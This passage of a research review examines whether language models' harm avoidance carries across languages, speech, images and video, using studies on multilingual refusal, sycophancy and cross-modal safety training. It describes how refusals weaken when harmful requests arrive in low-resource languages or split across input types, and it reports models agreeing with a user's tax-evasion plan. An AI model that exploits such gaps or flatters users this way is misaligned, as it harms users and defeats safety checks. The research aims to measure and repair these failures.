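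Replies to the post argue that a system that predicts people well will also represent what people *say* about values, and that the feedback may match this more closely than it matches the values themselves. In refusal training, the equivalent would be a concept such as "what a rater would object to", which is also abstract and applies in Yoruba, in speech and in photographs. Consistent refusal across languages and input types would therefore rule out a habit tied to English phrasing, but it wouldn't show that the model had learned to act on harm. The two concepts would lead to different refusals only where a rater would accept something harmful or object to something harmless.

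A reader of the 2025 update doubts the starting point, arguing that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the human mind, so an AI might not find them natural. Harm may include both kinds of concept. Death by poisoning seems like something any good predictor of the world would represent, whereas humiliation depends on how people feel about one another. That would fit the trouble models had with Bangla insults, though limited training data also explains it. Wentworth himself says it is a wide-open question how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment.

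### Aiming behaviour at the concept

Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why the connection is hard to make. People's values depend on things they infer and do not observe directly, such as whether someone they will never meet is happy. If *X* stands for these hidden facts and *u*(*X*) for how good they are, a person who knows only the evidence *e* has to judge by the expected value

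E[*u*(*X*) | *e*]

What the person cares about is *u*(*X*) itself. People want others to be happy, and not merely to seem happy.

In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as if the genocide hadn't happened. If another set of pictures includes news coverage of mass graves, the person ranks that world low. The AI may learn from this that people prefer an unreported genocide to a reported one.

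Preference training has the same structure, because raters judge a response by what they can see in it. A response with a well-hidden danger gets a good rating, and a harmless one with alarming vocabulary may get a bad one. The model then learns about apparent harm, which is how it comes to fail the criterion about cues. More ratings of the same kind would repeat the error. Raters who read only English also provide no evidence about how the model should respond in Yoruba.

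The hidden facts may not exist in the form people imagine. Someone might care about the happiness of ghosts, and it is unclear what an AI should then do on that person's behalf. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, Abram Demski (2021) calls this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the person and the AI divide the world into different things. He gives the example of depression, which many psychologists regard as a set of problems that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. An AI might understand each of those problems but have no concept of depression, and it should not respond by persuading people that their depression has gone.

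Demski answers that the AI need not share people's model, but people need good reason to believe that its estimates track what they care about, possibly better than their own estimates do. In the same way, a patient may trust a psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed the patient is. Likewise, a model might represent poisoning, fraud and cruelty separately, with no single feature for harm, and still respond correctly to all of them. The four criteria allow for this because they require behaviour to track harm but do not require one direction in activation space.

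### People who choose differently in another language

Applied strictly, the criterion about wording would also imply that many people don't hold values. In *Your Morals Depend on Language*, Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014) gave participants the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a man to his death in front of it. In one experiment with Spanish and English speakers, 18% chose to push him when reading the dilemma in their native language and 44% when reading it in a foreign one. In a milder version, where pulling a switch diverts the trolley towards one person, about 80% chose to pull it in either language.

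Psychologists call this the foreign-language effect. Later meta-analyses support it, although the average effect is small and varies with the type of dilemma and how well participants know the language. To find the cause, Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking More or Feeling Less?*, measured people's concern for outcomes separately from their reluctance to break moral rules. Using a foreign language weakened the reluctance and did not increase the concern for outcomes. The usual explanation is that a foreign language blunts the emotional reaction to the act.

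Nobody concludes that these participants lack values, or that they hold them only in Spanish. So a difference between languages is not enough to show that a model lacks a value either, which weakens the premise that a model with a value would apply it wherever it understood the harm. The mechanisms are even loosely similar. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages still registered as harmful, but less strongly than in high-resource ones.

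The comparison also fails in other ways. The footbridge dilemma pits two serious moral considerations against each other, so a small change in the strength of either can change the choice, and both answers express a value. Poisoning a neighbour's dog has nothing comparable in its favour. A bilingual person who would never help with that in English does not start giving instructions in Spanish, whereas GPT-4o mini almost stopped refusing harmful requests when they came in Yoruba. The participants were also only saying what they would do in a hypothetical situation, while a model that gives instructions is actually helping.

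We also have much more evidence about people. A person who would push the man in one language but not in the other can notice the inconsistency, feel uneasy about it and revise one of the answers. Friends have seen how that person treats others over many years, including in situations the person wasn't prepared for. Because of this background, a single inconsistency counts for little. A model's developers may have trained it on thousands of examples that resemble the test, so its good answers carry less weight.

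### Partial and uneven possession

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's account of attitudes allows for such inconsistency. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (2013), he argues that having an attitude means matching, closely enough, a profile of dispositions to act, react, think and feel in certain ways. One of his examples is Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous reactions to her students suggest otherwise. On this account, we describe Juliet accurately by saying which part of the profile she matches, and there is no further hidden fact about what she really believes.

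The behavioural sense of "value" used for language models excludes feelings, but the rest of Schwitzgebel's profile applies well. Researchers can ask how much of the profile, as defined by the four criteria, a model matches, rather than whether it has a policy or a value. A model might refuse consistently in ten languages, over-refuse on questions about poison, and give unprompted warnings only in English. It would hold the value in part, and researchers would learn more from a list of its failures than from deciding whether it has a policy or a value.

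Someone can hold a value and still sometimes fail to act on it, if something else explains the failure. A person who values courtesy isn't being rude when he doesn't return a greeting he didn't hear. Similarly, a model's failure to refuse a harmful request doesn't count against it if it didn't understand the request, but it does count if the model understood and its threshold for refusing is too high in Yoruba.

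One objection is that this account sets too low a bar for valuing something. Almost any surface-conditioned policy matches some of the profile, so even the program with the list of phrases would value avoiding harm a little. We can answer this by looking at where a model fails. If it mostly fails where harm is minor, disputed or hard to recognise, it behaves like someone with a weak or confused concern for others. But if it fails in whichever languages its training neglected, however serious the harm, its behaviour depends on the language when it should depend on the concept of harm.

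### Agreement with users in 38 languages

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this. It measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right, using prompts on 33 topics, including diet, politics and illegal activities. In one example, a user who plans to evade tax through an offshore company asks the model to agree that taxation is theft. Declining to endorse such a plan is a matter of advice, so the study covers more than refusals of requests for instructions.

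For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or declined, instead of having the model write its own. They then calculated the average log-probability per token that the model gave to each reply. The model counted as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply scored higher. The table gives sycophancy rates for 19 high-resource languages, 14 low-resource languages and five that are almost absent from instruction training (Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia). The last two columns show how many percentage points higher the rate was in the near-absent group than in the high-resource group.

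| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Near-absent | Rise, neutral topics | Rise, safety-critical topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% | 10.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% | 17.9 | 14.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% | 12.7 | 13.7 |
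| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% | 34.6 | 40.9 |

If concern about harm had carried over between languages better than other trained behaviour, agreement should have risen less on safety-critical topics than on neutral ones. Only Aya Expanse showed a clearly smaller rise. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models give no extra protection on safety-critical topics, but equal rises do not establish this. Suppose a model agreed with 10% of safety-critical prompts and 30% of neutral ones in English, and with 30% and 50% in Khmer. Agreement would rise by 20 percentage points on both, yet the model would still be more careful on safety-critical prompts in both languages. The figures support the weaker conclusion that changing the language raised agreement about as much on safety-critical topics as on neutral ones.

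Poor comprehension is a bigger problem for this test. Comparing two fixed replies means the model doesn't have to write in Khmer, but it still has to read it. A model that understood nothing and had no bias would pick the agreeing reply half the time, and in every row the rate moves towards 50% or slightly past it. Random choice cannot explain why several models picked the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Copying might explain it, because in the tax example the agreeing reply repeats the user's remarks about theft and smart people, and a model can assign high probability to repeated words without following the argument.

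Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M resisted agreeing about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training data and tokenizers suited to Indian languages, which make up most of the low-resource group. But Sarvam-M's agreement rate rose from 19.5% to 56.8% in the near-absent languages, the steepest change in the study. The pattern follows training coverage much more closely than the seriousness of the topic. Without a comprehension check for each prompt, though, it could equally reflect a limit on what the models understood or on what they would act on.

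## What happens when safety is trained on shared meaning

If a model represents harm in much the same way in every language, and training ties refusal to that representation, refusal should spread to languages that had no safety examples. Several research groups have built training methods on this idea, and their results test it. Those results need to be compared with ordinary safety training on the same examples, because even English-only training already carries over to many other languages.

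### Finding the layer where meaning dominates

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, began by looking for the layer at which a model organises its input by meaning. They gave the model the same questions in several languages and grouped the activations at each layer in two ways. One grouping put together everything in the same language, and the other put together all versions of the same question. They scored each grouping with the silhouette score, which is higher when groups are tight and well separated, and chose the layer

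*L*\* = argmax over *l* of [*S*(question, *l*) − *S*(language, *l*)]

This is the layer where grouping by question beats grouping by language by the widest margin. It was layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. In all seven models it fell between 43% and 68% of the way through the network, which agrees with earlier evidence that languages overlap most in the middle layers.

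The researchers chose the layer without regard to harm. But when they plotted harmful and harmless prompts in English and Swahili, the harmful prompts in both languages clustered together at the middle layers. In the early and late layers, the two languages formed separate clusters, each with its own boundary between harmful and harmless. There is therefore little reason to expect a classifier that learned the English boundary in a late layer to work in Swahili.

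### How LASA turns the shared signal into a refusal

The method has two training stages. In the first, the researchers froze the language model and trained a small network to label requests as harmful or harmless from the activations at the chosen layer. In the second, they trained the model to take the label into account when it replies. They used KTO, a form of preference training that needs only single responses marked good or bad. When the small network flags a request, the system adds a written instruction to refuse in the user's language.

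LASA therefore bypasses the model's own readout. The label reaches the model as text, and the model only has to follow the instruction.

Both stages used safety examples in English, Chinese and Korean. Across ten test languages, including these three, the average unsafe-response rate fell from 24.7% to 2.8% in Llama, and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters ended at about 3% to 4%. The table covers only the seven languages not used in this training: Arabic, Bengali, Italian, Javanese, Swahili, Thai and Vietnamese. It shows the average of the unsafe-response rates on MultiJail and a translated version of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests. The KTO and ORPO columns show results from ordinary preference training in the same three languages as the safety examples.

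| Model and test languages | Unmodified | KTO | ORPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven | 25.4% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Swahili only | 52.0% | 22.0% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all seven | 23.4% | 14.6% | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Swahili only | 71.0% | 65.0% | 50.5% | 19.0% |

In Llama, ordinary KTO training achieved about nine tenths of LASA's improvement, so most of the transfer did not depend on finding the right layer. In Qwen, however, KTO hardly changed the rate for Swahili, while LASA cut it by 52 percentage points. Qwen's middle layer must have contained a usable signal of harm in Swahili that ordinary training did not connect to refusal.

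GPT-4o graded the replies. It was least reliable in Swahili, agreeing with a manual check 80% of the time, compared with 96.5% overall. This error is too small to explain the Qwen result. The choice of layer also mattered. With the classifier on Llama's last layer, the average rate across all ten languages was 8.0%, worse than the 4.4% from KTO alone.

LASA did less well when the model had to infer the harm. Yang and colleagues tested it on harmful requests written partly in emoji. When the emoji closely matched the original words, the unsafe-response rate fell from 29% to 3%. When the emoji conveyed the meaning only indirectly, the rate fell from 33% to 11%, compared with 4% under ordinary ORPO training. The researchers acknowledge that the classifier can use only what the model has computed by the middle layer.

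They did not test over-refusal, and they used only requests that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless. The classifier may therefore respond partly to dangerous subject matter rather than harm, as Balani and Panda's classifiers did.

### Making translations look alike inside the model

LASA uses a shared representation that the model already has. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model to represent the same request more similarly across languages. It combines ordinary preference training on English replies with a consistency loss, which penalizes the model when translations of the same request produce different activations.

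For each request, the method takes the activation at the last token in each of *m* languages, normally from the final layer. A learned linear map converts each activation into a vector, which the method scales to length 1. The *m* vectors become the columns of a matrix, and its singular values *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ … measure how far the columns extend along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the columns lie along one line, only *σ*₁ is above zero. The loss for one request is

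*L*(consistency) = −log [exp(*σ*₁/*τ*) / Σ exp(*σ*ⱼ/*τ*)]

and the full training objective is

*L*(total) = *L*(preference) + *λ* *L*(consistency)

The constant *τ* controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between the singular values, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. For two languages whose vectors have a cosine of *c*, between 0 and 1, the singular values are √(1 + *c*) and √(1 − *c*). If *τ* is 0.2, the loss is 0.69 when the vectors are at right angles, 0.07 when the cosine is 0.5, and below 0.001 when they are parallel. This term contains no information about safety, so the model learns which replies are safe only from the English examples.

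The researchers trained on 2,835 requests in ten languages, with replies in English only. The table shows the share of replies from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that were judged safe. DPO is the preference training they used.

| Language | Unmodified | English DPO | DPO with consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |
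| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| Average of all ten | 59.6% | 66.4% | 95.9% |

Some of the replies that failed this test were probably not harmful. On MultiJail, where the grader could also mark a reply as invalid, the unmodified model gave harmful answers to 31% of Swahili requests. The two sets of requests differ, but a gap this large suggests that many of the Swahili failures in the table were poor or irrelevant replies.

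The nine languages other than English had no example replies, but they did have translated requests, so they were not fully held out. Five languages in MultiJail (Italian, Javanese, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese) had neither. Their average unsafe-response rate in Qwen was 8.1% at the start, 3.6% after English DPO and 0.5% with the consistency loss. In Gemma 2 the rates were 4.1%, 2.8% and 0.4%. Safety training did transfer to these languages, but the models were already fairly safe in them, and only Javanese was in Deng and colleagues' low-resource group.

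### Matching at the final layer

Bu and colleagues found that safety improved most when they applied the consistency loss to the last layers, whereas LASA's classifier worked best in the middle layers. These findings are compatible because a classifier needs a layer where the model already represents the languages similarly, while the consistency loss can create that similarity. The success of the consistency loss is therefore weaker evidence than the success of the classifier that the original model had a shared representation of harm.

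The final layer's activation at the last token of the prompt determines the first word of the reply. If training makes that activation for a Swahili request resemble the one for the same request in English, it may also make the model begin its reply as it would in English. This could explain why the trained model often answered in English when the request was in a low-resource language. Such training could also produce refusals without improving how the model recognises harm, since the opening words of a reply strongly influence the rest.

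Another experiment tested how much the training depends on accurate translations. The researchers damaged 30% of the translated sentences by cutting them short, adding stray characters or inserting unrelated text. The share of safe replies stayed at about 96%, while scores on a multilingual knowledge test fell from 52.7% to 45.8%. The researchers infer that safety is a high-level property that tolerates some noise. But if the training didn't need exact matches in meaning, the model may have learned something cruder, such as refusing requests it only partly understands. In discussing their examples, the researchers attribute refusals in low-resource languages partly to the model's uncertainty about the request's meaning, which offers some support for this explanation.

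The training requests all came from a safety dataset, and the preferred reply was always the safe one, so the models had little incentive to learn when not to refuse. They still answered ordinary multiple-choice questions in other languages, so they did not learn to refuse everything. Qwen's score on the multilingual knowledge test fell only from 55.2% to 52.7%, and Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Harmless requests that look dangerous would be a more informative test, but the study did not include them.

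### Training only selected pathways

*Who Bridges Safety?* describes a method that updates less than 1% of a model's parameters. It selects them in four steps:

1. For each language, it measures how much each neuron contributes to refusals of 802 harmful requests and to normal replies to 1,000 harmless ones. It keeps neurons that rank in the top 3% of their layer for refusals but not for normal replies.
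2. It links neurons in neighbouring layers in two ways. Some pairs tend to be active together on harmful requests more than on harmless ones. In other pairs, setting the first neuron to its average value for harmless requests changes the second more than similar changes to random neurons do.
3. It compares the links in English with those in each other language. Links that appear in both form the shared pathway.
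4. It trains only the parameters associated with the English pathway, which contains all the shared ones.

The main experiments used translated requests and refusals in the other languages, so their low unsafe-response rates don't show transfer. The paper gives an approximation that separates transfer from direct training. After one small update, the safety loss in another language changes by about

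Δ*L* ≈ −*η* (*g*₁ · *g*₂ + *α* ‖*g*₂‖²)

where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of the English and other-language losses on the shared pathway, *η* is the size of the update and *α* is the weight on the other-language examples. A gradient shows how changing each parameter would change the loss. The second term comes from direct training in the other language, and it can only help. The first term is the transfer from English, and it helps only if both languages need similar changes to the shared parameters.

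Two experiments tested transfer more directly. In the first, the researchers left one language at a time out of Gemma's training. Across five languages, the average unsafe-response rate on MultiJail in the omitted language fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. In Bengali, it fell from 13.0% to 7.3%. In the second, they trained Gemma on only English examples. Its average rate fell from 12.3% to 3.9%, close to the 2.3% it reached when trained on examples in all the languages.

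Qwen3 with eight billion parameters did much worse when trained in English alone, with a rate of 23.4% on MultiJail compared with 8.3% after training in all the languages. The paper appears to have swapped this model's starting rates on its two test sets. If so, the model started at 22.8%, and the English examples did not help on MultiJail. A shared pathway is evidently not enough for transfer in every model.

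The choice of parameters also mattered less in Llama than in Qwen3. When the researchers trained randomly chosen pathways of the same size as the selected ones, Llama's rate on MultiJail fell from 31.9% to 9.0%, compared with 5.0% for the selected pathways. Most of Llama's improvement therefore came from the training examples. In Qwen3, training random pathways reduced the rate only from 28.1% to 26.9%, while training the selected ones reduced it to 8.3%.

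This study also checked for over-refusal. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, the refusal rate fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. On multilingual exam questions, no model refused more than 0.6%. These results are evidence against a large increase in indiscriminate refusal. But XSTest is in English, and exam questions seldom look dangerous, so the checks provide little evidence about how the models handle harmless but alarming questions in the languages where the training was meant to improve safety.

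### A moderation model and unseen input types

The three refusal methods varied only the language. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between text, images, video and audio. OmniGuard is a moderation model, which classifies content as safe or unsafe but does not refuse requests. Its results can therefore show whether recognition of harm transfers, but not whether refusal does.

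The researchers began with Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that already handled all four types of input. They trained it on examples labelled as safe or unsafe, with written explanations of the labels. They repeated the training, leaving out one input type each time. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed harm and false alarms and have a maximum of 100. The first column shows the original model's average scores across the study's main tests.

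| Input type | Before safety training | Included in training | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.6 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Image | 56.3 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 66.5 | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 54.8 | 64.6 | 65.1 |

The text scores in the last two columns may be accuracies rather than F1 scores, since the final model, trained on all four types, had an F1 of only 77.2 on text. The paper's averages of 81.8 for included types and 79.4 for omitted ones leave out audio. Including audio lowers them to 77.5 and 75.8.

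Leaving an input type out of safety training reduced performance only slightly, and the model still did much better on the omitted type than before safety training. This is good evidence that learning to recognise harm in some types of input helps with others. But some of the improvement could have a simpler cause. The model applies a written safety policy to each input, so training may have taught it how to use the policy and how strict to be, which would help with any kind of content.

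The audio result is also not fully independent of text, because one of the two audio tests was a text benchmark converted to speech. Performance on that test dropped when the researchers removed text from the training data. Zhu and colleagues conclude that what the model learns from a harmful sentence in text carries over to the same sentence in speech. Transfer between two forms of the same words is easier than recognising a harmful scene in a video after training on text.

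### What a successful repair shows

The researchers provided no safety examples in Swahili, yet the model began to refuse in Swahili after training. This suggests that the original model already had usable information about harm in that language, which ordinary training had left unused.

LASA best supports this argument because its classifier learned from a frozen model, so the signal it found was already there. The recalibration experiments by Aziz and colleagues also support it, since they left the models' weights unchanged. Llama's results suggest that ordinary training used much of this signal, while Qwen's Swahili results suggest that it used very little.

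But the argument does not show that the repaired model holds a value. LASA closely resembles the imagined system that classifies harmful requests accurately but might still recommend oleander, a poisonous plant, to a family with a puppy. The safety tests in all three refusal studies used harmful requests, and the general tests measured knowledge, reasoning and conversation. None of the studies tested whether concern about harm affected the model's advice or its choices in a longer task.

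A model that refuses too broadly could produce the same low unsafe-response rates. It might have learned to decline any request about a dangerous subject, or any request it interprets poorly in an unfamiliar language. Harmless questions that look dangerous would reveal this, but none of the three refusal studies reports asking them in languages left out of training.

All the models had received safety training from their developers before these experiments, and that training may have included some of the held-out languages. The new examples may have strengthened refusals that were already partly in place, as may also have happened in the English-only experiments of Krasnodębska and colleagues. The test requests were also mostly translations from English collections, so even when the language was new, the kinds of harm were familiar.

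## Whether one model for text, images and speech behaves more consistently

Developers increasingly offer a single multimodal model that accepts text, images, speech and sometimes video. The same network processes typed and spoken questions, which is a reason to expect consistent safety. OmniGuard's results suggest that recognition of harm can carry over from one input type to another. Whether refusal also carries over may depend on how developers build the model and which examples they use to train refusals.

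### Two ways to build a multimodal model

The most common method is to connect encoders to a finished language model. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a review of designs, calls this late fusion. Leaving out the part that produces the output, it amounts to

output = LLM(*P*₁(*E*₁(*m*₁)), *P*₂(*E*₂(*m*₂)), …)

Each *m* is an input, such as a photograph or a recording, and *E* is its encoder. A projector *P* converts the encoder's output into the form in which the language model receives text.

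The alternative, early fusion, uses one operator *T* to convert every input into the same kind of token, and developers train one network on all of them from the start:

output = Transformer(*T*(*m*₁), *T*(*m*₂), …)

Some designs fall in between and feed images or sound into the middle layers.

With connected encoders, refusals trained in text should carry over to speech if the projector gives a recording a representation close to that of the same words typed. Training the projector on transcripts and captions encourages this, because the language model needs the meaning to produce the right words. But that training does not measure whether the projector also preserves the features that trigger refusal.

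Joint training gives more reason to expect refusals learned in text to transfer to images and speech. The network learns to handle all three before it is trained to refuse, so refusal training in text can draw on representations they share. However, text-only examples could tie refusal to features that only text activates.

Both designs should therefore transfer refusals best where different inputs produce similar internal activity. *The Alignment Curse* (2026) proves more generally that closer text and audio representations imply closer outputs, including unsafe ones. A close match between text and speech representations can thus transfer the weaknesses of text safety training to speech along with the refusals.

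Developers' labels don't always show which design they used. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) says models of this kind typically have separate encoders, projectors and a pretrained language model. It also describes three such models, including Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6, as "end-to-end". The term can mean that developers trained the connected parts together, without starting from scratch.

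### The same requests in 24 forms

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) made the broadest comparison across input types. It put each of 972 harmful requests from existing test sets into 24 forms, which gave 23,328 test cases. Four forms use text, images, video or audio alone, eight combine text with one other input type, and twelve combine text and audio with an image or video.

The researchers also asked each model a harmless question about what it perceived in the input, and scored safety only where the model had understood. If *a* is the unsafe-response rate on those inputs and *r* is the refusal rate, the safety score for one form is

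*s* = (1 − *a*)(1 + 0.5*r*) / 1.5

A model that refuses every request scores 1. One that always gives a harmless reply but never refuses scores 0.67. The consistency score depends on *σ*, the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores:

consistency = *e*^(−5*σ*)

A standard deviation of 0.04 gives a consistency of 0.82, and one of 0.17 gives 0.43. The table shows eight of the eleven models tested.

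| Model | Safety, one input type | Safety, text and one other | Safety, text, audio and visuals | Average safety | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
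| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Unified-IO 2 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall. Gemini 3 Pro appears to tie with it on average safety, but putting the published rates into the formula gives Gemini 3 Pro about 0.69, compared with 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

VITA-1.5 was the least consistent. Its unsafe-response rate was 5% on single input types and about 37% on combinations. A developer who tested only single inputs would have ranked it among the safest models in the study.

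Unified-IO 2 had the highest consistency score and the lowest safety score, because it gave harmful answers to around 60% of requests whatever their form. Consistency is therefore weak evidence about a model's values unless the model is also reasonably safe. The consistency score also compares averages, so it can be high even when a model treats individual requests inconsistently. If a model refused half of the requests only in text and the other half only in speech, the two forms would get the same safety score even though the model treated every request differently in text and speech.

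These results allow a rough comparison of the two designs. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) describes the whole Gemini series as "natively multimodal", yet the four Gemini models tested had consistency scores from 0.55 to 0.82. Connected-encoder models varied about as much, with 0.45 for MiniCPM-o and 0.72 for the similarly sized Qwen2.5-Omni. Factors other than the broad type of design therefore seem to affect consistency.

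Unified-IO 2 is the most interesting case because its developers trained its main network from scratch on text, images and sound together. Pan and colleagues class it among the models with minimal safety training. It behaved uniformly across input types, as the argument from architectural unity predicts, but it did so by complying with harmful requests.

### How far refusals trained in text carry over

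Connected-encoder models often stop refusing a harmful request when part of it moves into an image. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that the average refusal rate of four open models was about 32% lower for combined text and image inputs than for text alone. Two of the models, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, refused under 5% of harmful combined requests. The researchers checked whether the replies that weren't refusals addressed the harmful request, and concluded that the models had perceived the request but the safety mechanism had failed.

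Pan and colleagues tested transfer more directly by giving MiniCPM-o 2.6 further safety training. Two of their datasets contained only text, and two contained images with text. The table gives unsafe-response rates on requests the model understood.

| Training data | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
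| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard (image and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL (image and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Text-only training carried over to speech and images, but unevenly. With HH-Harmless, the unsafe-response rate fell by 63% in text, 46% in speech with text and 35% in images with text. A policy tied only to typed words would not explain the improvement in speech, but the reductions would have been more even if the model had learned a disposition that applied equally wherever it understood the request.

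Pan and colleagues conclude that safety training works best on the input types it covers and much less well on others. The image results don't fit this conclusion well. Neither VLGuard nor SPA-VL contains audio, yet each cut the rate for speech with text by about two thirds, more than either text dataset did. Perhaps the image examples taught the model to refuse when part of the harm lies outside the typed words, which would also apply to speech. But the datasets also differ in content and training method, and those differences could instead explain the result.

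The researchers also converted text and image examples into the forms used in the tests and trained the model on those. The converted examples worked only slightly better than the originals, which means much of what the model could learn from the examples had already transferred without conversion. Gains were smallest for requests that combined an image, speech and text. Training on every input type may therefore not be enough when the model has to combine several of them.

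None of these tests measured over-refusal. Accuracy on a general multimodal test fell only from 44.8% to between 42.6% and 44.0%, but that test does not measure whether the trained model would refuse to help someone who photographs a garden plant and asks whether it could poison her dog.

### Where the refusal signal weakens

Pictures generated from a text prompt can add or lose details, so a model may refuse more or less often because the meaning of the request has changed. Wang and colleagues built AdvBench-Omni to avoid this problem. They presented each of 520 harmful and 500 harmless requests in 11 variants, for a total of 11,220 samples. Images and videos showed the written words, and a speech generator read them aloud. In the combined variants, the researchers split each request between input types, so the model had to put the pieces together.

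Qwen2.5-Omni refused more than 90% of harmful requests when they used a single input type, whichever type it was. It refused 83.7% when the request combined text and speech, 78.9% with text and an image, and 74.2% with text and video. MiniCPM-o's refusal rate fell to about 50% on combined requests. Qwen2.5-Omni still answered 98% of harmless requests that combined text with speech or video, so it was not responding at random. It answered 89% of harmless requests that combined text with an image, so with images it refused too many harmless requests as well as too few harmful ones.

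The researchers examined Qwen2.5-Omni's internals to find where these refusals were lost. They took the harmfulness direction from text requests and scored each request along it at every layer. They rescaled the scores so that the average harmless text request has a strength of 0 and the average harmful one has a strength of 1.

For requests with a single input type, the strength of the harm signal stayed above 0.9 from layer 16 onwards. For combined requests, it rose to about 0.95 at layer 12, then dropped sharply and recovered only to about 0.7. The signal was therefore present in the middle of the network but weakened before the model produced its answer. Aziz and colleagues found similarly weak signals in low-resource languages.

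A signal could be weak because it points in the wrong direction or because it is smaller. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues computed a separate harmfulness direction for each variant and kept its full length, the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. The directions for images, speech and video alone had cosines of 0.90 to 0.97 with the text direction and were 85% to 101% as long. For combined requests, the cosines were 0.73 to 0.86 and the lengths were 45% to 72% of the text direction's. They attribute 88% of the variation in signal strength to length and 10% to direction.

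With the two averages closer together, steering the model more strongly towards refusal is likely to cause over-refusal too. In the steering experiments, adding a small amount of a direction shared by all input types raised the average refusal rate on combined requests from 78.9% to 92.4%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 95.2% to 93.7%. Adding five times as much stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the model then answered only 46.2% of harmless requests.

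Wang and colleagues also trained small networks to choose the dose for each request. No training example combined text, audio and visuals, so the three-part requests in Omni-SafetyBench tested transfer. In Qwen2.5-Omni, refusals of requests with text, an image and audio rose from 52.5% to 99.9%. In MiniCPM-o they rose only from 25.5% to 40.9%, and with video in place of the image they fell slightly, from 58.4% to 54.9%. Using a shared direction evidently restores refusals much better in one connected-encoder model than in another.

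Two other studies found signals of harm shared across input types. *SafeNexus* (2026) identified neurons that respond to harm in text, images and audio, and training them also reduced unsafe answers on video. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a moderation model that averaged 83.7% on four text-only tests, 1.2 points above the best dedicated text moderator, although none of its training examples consisted of text alone. However, those examples paired images with text, and the model was built from one that could already process text, so this was not a transfer from images to an unfamiliar input type.

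### What developers report about speech

Developers can compare text and speech in the models they deploy, but they seldom publish the results. The clearest published comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). OpenAI says it trained a single network end to end to process all text, image and audio inputs and outputs. OpenAI converted existing text safety tests into synthetic speech and graded the words of the replies.

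| Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe replies | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Avoids over-refusal | 0.89 | 0.91 |

OpenAI concluded that refusals trained in text had carried over to audio. The over-refusal scores strengthen this result, because they show that GPT-4o's perfect safety score in speech did not come from refusing more often. But the speech tests used the same sentences as the text tests, read in clear synthetic voices, and either design should transfer refusals best under those conditions. OpenAI had also trained the model on a range of recorded voices after pretraining, so text examples were not its only preparation for speech.

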